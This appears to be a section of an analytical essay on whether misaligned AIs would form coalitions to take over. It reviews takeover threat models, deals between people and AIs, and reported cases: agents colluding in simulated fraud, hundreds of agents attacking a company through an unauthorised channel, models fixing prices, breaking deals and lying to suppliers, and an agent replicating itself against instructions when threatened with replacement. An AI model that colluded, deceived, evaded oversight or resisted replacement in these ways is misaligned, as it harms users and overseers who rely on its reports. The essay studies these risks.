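*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* also has a simpler explanation for why rivals might join forces against the weak. In its example, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe, and a clever member of the tribe offers each of them help against the other. But the nations share a history that the tribe doesn't know, and they talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so they see through the scheme and use it in their own negotiations. On this account, the powerful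 can join forces without any loyalty to one another, because they can go through more rounds of bargaining and the result comes to favor those who took part.

A commenter replied that colonisation didn't go like this, because the colonisers mostly fought each other and Native peoples took sides. The commenter added that the choice of ally seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The essay's author asked how often the colonised ended up better off, but the commenter had claimed only that outcomes varied greatly. The commenter also suggested another coalition, in which partly aligned AIs side with humanity and the misaligned ones band together in response, like the Allies and the Axis.

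Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, doubts that a coalition between people and AIs would last. He notes that European powers divided up other continents while they were at war with each other, and often cut their native allies out of the eventual deal. Suppose that people and most of the AIs defeat one AI. He argues that somebody has to be the next target, and since AIs gain power faster than people do, people eventually become more of a liability than an asset to their allies. AIs could also win human support with promises they don't intend to keep.

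A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that AIs would naturally form a coalition against us. Kokotajlo had compared people to horses, which coordinate badly and lost out to humans. The sceptic pointed out that horses didn't build humans or bring them into horse society, each to serve a particular horse. Kokotajlo answered by imagining an Atlantis that forbids its people to understand European technology but hires more and more Europeans from 1500 onwards. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the natives a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. He thinks Atlanteans in 1500 should be afraid, even though the newcomers start out as servants.

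The story is a fair warning against relying on divisions among the newcomers. But its Europeans arrive with their own ambitions, which the Atlanteans did not shape. Developers do try to shape what AIs want, and we can't learn from the comparison how badly they will fail.

### What people could offer

In 2025 Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published a response to *AI 2027*. In a discussion of that response, one participant asked why AIs would collude with each other instead of with some human group. A single AI faction that sided with people could inform on the rest. People can make their offers openly and back them with legal institutions they intend to uphold. An AI that plans to lie and break the law to seize power is a less credible partner, and revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win.

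Another participant answered that the AIs would try to ensure that each of them still had bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. The participant added that if this turned out to be very difficult, a coordinated takeover would seem meaningfully less likely.

The defender of the takeover story also thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, even if it would prevent a takeover. The sceptic conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not. But only a few people need to agree to a payment, and an easily satisfied AI doesn't need a large one. The defender doubted that a few individuals could give AIs lasting legal rights without a government's support, though an easily satisfied AI might be happy with a big bitcoin wallet. They also disagreed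 about AI informers. The defender thought that once AIs were capable enough, people would probably be unable to judge which faction was telling the truth. The sceptic thought some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as evidence that an AI had tried to copy its weights out of the company.

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (September 2025), Carlsmith sees the most promise in rewarding cooperation from AIs that are not yet superintelligent, since an AI that could easily take over could also take the reward. Rewarding weaker AIs is difficult too. People may not know what an AI wants, though they could offer something widely useful, such as a safe supply of computing power, or save a copy of the AI and work out its wishes later. They would have to make the reward depend on cooperation they can verify, because resources also help an AI to rebel. The AI would also have to believe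 the promise, and Carlsmith is more optimistic about this when rewards arrive soon. The size of the reward may be the most serious obstacle, because an AI with long-term goals and no limit to the resources it could use is the most likely to want power and would need the largest reward.

Redwood Research uses a story about a fictional company to argue for making deals with AIs early. In March 2028 the company's model CoCo-Q automates software engineering, but the safety team can't tell whether it is scheming. CoCo-Q never attempts a takeover. That December the company deploys its successor, CoCo-R, which can automate all of AI research, and this eventually leads to a takeover. A deal with CoCo-Q might have revealed the problem in time. However, haggling can reveal that an AI is misaligned. One idea in the discussion of *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is to tell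 trustworthy AIs to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that a misaligned one doesn't stand out.

Even a deal that both sides like may break down. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard model of war in which two sides divide a pot of resources. If each has an even chance of winning and fighting would destroy a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from war. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4.

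A bargain may fail if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning will soon rise to 0.9. They can then insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves people with at most 0.28. People would expect 0.4 from fighting now, so they have a reason to attack first, and the AIs can predict this. The AIs could promise not to use their future strength, but people would find that hard to believe. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance, such as one that lets AIs improve themselves or lets people keep an off-switch. Goldstein therefore thinks there is a significant chance of war even if both sides are rational. He has in mind AIs of roughly human-level power, since the model doesn't apply when one side can defeat the other with almost no losses.

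Goldstein also describes how AIs might learn to act together, starting with strikes at companies that employ them and going on to shared funds and police forces. But AIs with different goals would also face shifts in power among themselves. If one company's AIs improve faster than another's, the AIs that fall behind would have the same reason as people to doubt a promise to share the world.

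## What AI agents have done when they could act together

Researchers have put groups of AI agents into simulated social networks and markets where they could coordinate, and in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. None of these agents is known to have wanted to take over anything, but the cases are still relevant to the objection that takeover arguments make coordination look easier than it is. How relevant they are depends on whether the agents had the same weights or the same task, whether agents with different goals made a deal, and whether they could have sided with people instead.

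### Agents with the same task

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a simulated social network on which ten AI agents try to defraud a hundred users. All ten run on the same model and have the same goal of making as much money as possible from scams. Before acting, an agent can read private messages from the others and write to them for advice or help. Another model, Qwen-2.5-32b, plays all the users.

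The researchers tested 18 models as the fraudsters. DeepSeek-R1 was by far the most harmful, defrauding 41% of the users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was next at 17%, and most models defrauded 6% or less. In the DeepSeek-R1 runs, one agent would take the lead and give the others supporting roles, and they sometimes suggested their own tactics.

The researchers then ran DeepSeek-R1 again with cooperation switched off. The share of users who lost money fell from 41% to 17%, and the share of private conversations that ended in fraud fell from 60.2% to 35%. So these agents could coordinate, and doing so more than doubled the share of users who lost money. Shanghai AI Lab attributes the model's high success to collusion, not to what each agent can do individually. That seems only partly right, because 17% equals the highest share that any other model reached in the main experiment, where the agents could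 cooperate.

A larger group of fraudsters did not defraud a larger share of users. With DeepSeek-V3, ten fraudsters among a hundred users had defrauded 18% of them after 100 steps of the simulation, while a hundred fraudsters among a thousand users had defrauded 16.5%. These figures are rough, since the same model reached only 11% in the main experiment with ten fraudsters and a hundred users.

The test is better evidence of ability than of willingness. The researchers gave the fraudster agents the same criminal goal and a way to talk, so the agents didn't have to find each other, agree on what they wanted or worry about who would get the money. They could side with the users only by refusing to take part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused when the harmful intent was obvious. In one version the fraudsters and the users were all copies of Qwen-2.5-32b, and the fraudsters still cheated 4%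 of the users. Sharing weights didn't make the two groups cooperate, though the fraudsters probably couldn't tell that the users were copies of themselves.

In the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the agents organised their own cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

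One doubt about step 4 of Carlsmith's argument is that AIs might want to coordinate but lack a way to communicate. This incident weakens that doubt, because hundreds of agents acted together through a channel they weren't supposed to have. But it is much weaker evidence that AIs with different goals would join forces. According to METR, the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answer keys. An agent can share that information without having less of it, so the agents had nothing to divide. They could also all want it during a test without wanting the same long-term future.

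About 500 of the agents did not join. Anyone who assumes that similar agents will act together has to explain this, though an agent can stay out without objecting. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were the likely attackers, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. So if any of the 500 tried to warn people, it doesn't seem to have helped much.

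### Rivals that make deals and break them

Deals between AIs with different goals are harder to study, and much of the evidence comes from simulated vending machines. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages a vending business for a simulated year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It also runs an arena version, in which several models have machines at the same location and can email each other. Each model's score depends only on its own money, so the models compete, but they can all gain by agreeing to keep prices high.

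Claude Opus 4.6 arranged a price-fixing cartel in early 2026, in a game against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude World reports that all three rivals joined and that the agreed prices were $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one rival, in connection with the price of water. Futurism reports that water rose to $3, so at least part of the plan worked, and it quotes Opus as writing "My pricing coordination worked!" A model can therefore propose a deal to unfamiliar models in ordinary emails, and have some of them accept it, without being able to read their code.

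AI agents that make a deal may not keep it. In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs ran the arena with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, models from three different companies. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus cut its price to $2.14 too.

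To see how tempting it is to cheat, suppose that customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine, or divide equally if the prices are the same. At $2.15, each of the three machines sells 30 bottles and makes 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. A machine that charges $2.14 while the others keep their word sells all 90 and makes 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. Once the others match it, each makes $19.20. Cheating is therefore very profitable until the others react, which took Opus a day in this case.

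Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers the same games. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements in them, Sol two and Kimi one. TechFeed adds that Opus dropped one agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi's prices. Opus also became a wholesaler, offering its competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices and threatening a price war if they refused. This is a form of coordination, but the stronger party imposes it and the weaker one has little reason to be loyal.

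Carlsmith asks why AIs would benefit from joining a coalition if they have to divide what they win, and this record makes the question more pressing. In the invented example of four AIs with different goals, each expects a quarter of a world worth 100, and obedience is worth 20. If an AI thinks its partners will cut it out of its share half of the time, the expected value of a successful takeover drops from 25 to 12.5, so it should prefer to obey even if success is certain. An AI that plans to cheat its partners would expect more from a takeover, but they might guess its plan.

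These promises were also fairly easy to check. A rival's lower price shows up quickly in lost sales, whereas a promise to share power would be tested only after the takeover, when the strongest partner may no longer need the others. But a cartel gives its members a new reason to cheat with every bottle they sell, and a takeover might not. More capable AIs might also find better ways to bind each other than sending emails. The broken cartels show that getting other AIs to agree to a plan is much easier than getting them to keep to it, but they don't show that AIs with different goals could never cooperate against people.

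People could not lose control of anything in the games Andon Labs ran, and Inc. Russia notes that the models knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models reliably can. Still, his company treats the benchmark more as a source of individual observations than as a basis for confidently ranking models by trustworthiness.

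Models also differ in whether they start cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations that the company uses internally. At one point it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. An AI that wants to control its partners like this may be good at building a coalition, but potential partners would have reason not to join.

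### Reporting another AI

The players could complain to a simulated management. After GPT-5.6 Sol cut its price to $2.14 and Opus matched it, Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking a price-fixing agreement that Sol had broken first.

This doesn't look like loyalty to people, but the sceptics who expect AI factions to inform on each other don't rely on loyalty. They think an AI might side with people when it benefits from doing so, and Sol turned to the authorities as soon as it thought they could hurt a rival. The management never acted on the complaints it received, so we can't tell from the games whether the models would have informed on each other more often if it had worked. Nobody offered them a reward for exposing a cartel, either. A better test would reward the first member to expose a cartel and see whether the other models still dared to join one.

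Sol also exaggerated its innocence, which supports the worry that people may not be able to judge which AI is telling the truth. In this case, a dated list of prices would settle the question. Evidence about a plan to take over might be harder to judge, especially if the AIs had written it.

No agent in these games had the job of supervising another, whereas Carlsmith's argument centres on people relying on agents B, C and D to restrain A. A competitor gains when its rival gets into trouble, but an overseer may gain nothing, and it may have the same weights as the AI it is watching or be its predecessor. The complaint about Opus is therefore weak evidence that an AI monitor would report a power grab, and the cartels are weak evidence that it would stay silent.

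### Earlier and later models

Several of the vending games included more than one model from the same company. When Opus 4.6 set up its cartel, one of its rivals was Opus 4.5, the model it was replacing. But the players used human names. Inc. quotes a message in which Opus 4.6 calls GPT-5.2 "Owen Johnson". If Opus 4.6 didn't know which competitor was its predecessor, it couldn't have favoured that model. Both models were also running at the same time, so Opus 4.5 had no opportunity to sacrifice something for a future model's benefit, as GPT-6 does for GPT-8 in Carlsmith's example.

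In a different experiment that comes a little closer to that situation, Shanghai AI Lab threatened agents with replacement. An agent had to keep an online service running under heavy load, and could do so by launching more copies of itself. In one version, its instructions also told it not to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then launched a copy in two of ten trials. When the instructions added that the agent would be shut down and replaced by another if it failed, it did so in three of ten.

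The researchers interpret this as a sign that survival pressure makes the agent more willing to break rules. One extra trial out of ten is weak evidence for that, although o4-mini also launched more copies than it needed in two trials with the threat and in none without it. The threat didn't change how often the other three models launched copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did, Claude Sonnet 4 always did, and Qwen3-32b did in nine trials out of ten in each version. More importantly, the replacement appears here only as a punishment. An experiment on cooperation across generations would have to let an agent give something up to help its replacement, and vary whether the replacement shared its goals or could be expected to return the help.

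The vending games do offer some evidence about how similar one model is to the next, which the case for cooperation across generations also depends on. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Less than two months after those results came out, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never taken part. Neither of its rivals colluded either.

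Carlsmith expects successive generations to have fairly similar values, but here a single update coincided with a large change in how a model treated other AIs. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 5.5 played four games instead of six and had different opponents. The new model may also simply have become better at recognising what testers disapprove of. It refused to collude but still lied to suppliers. In one case it reduced each price it had paid by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices.
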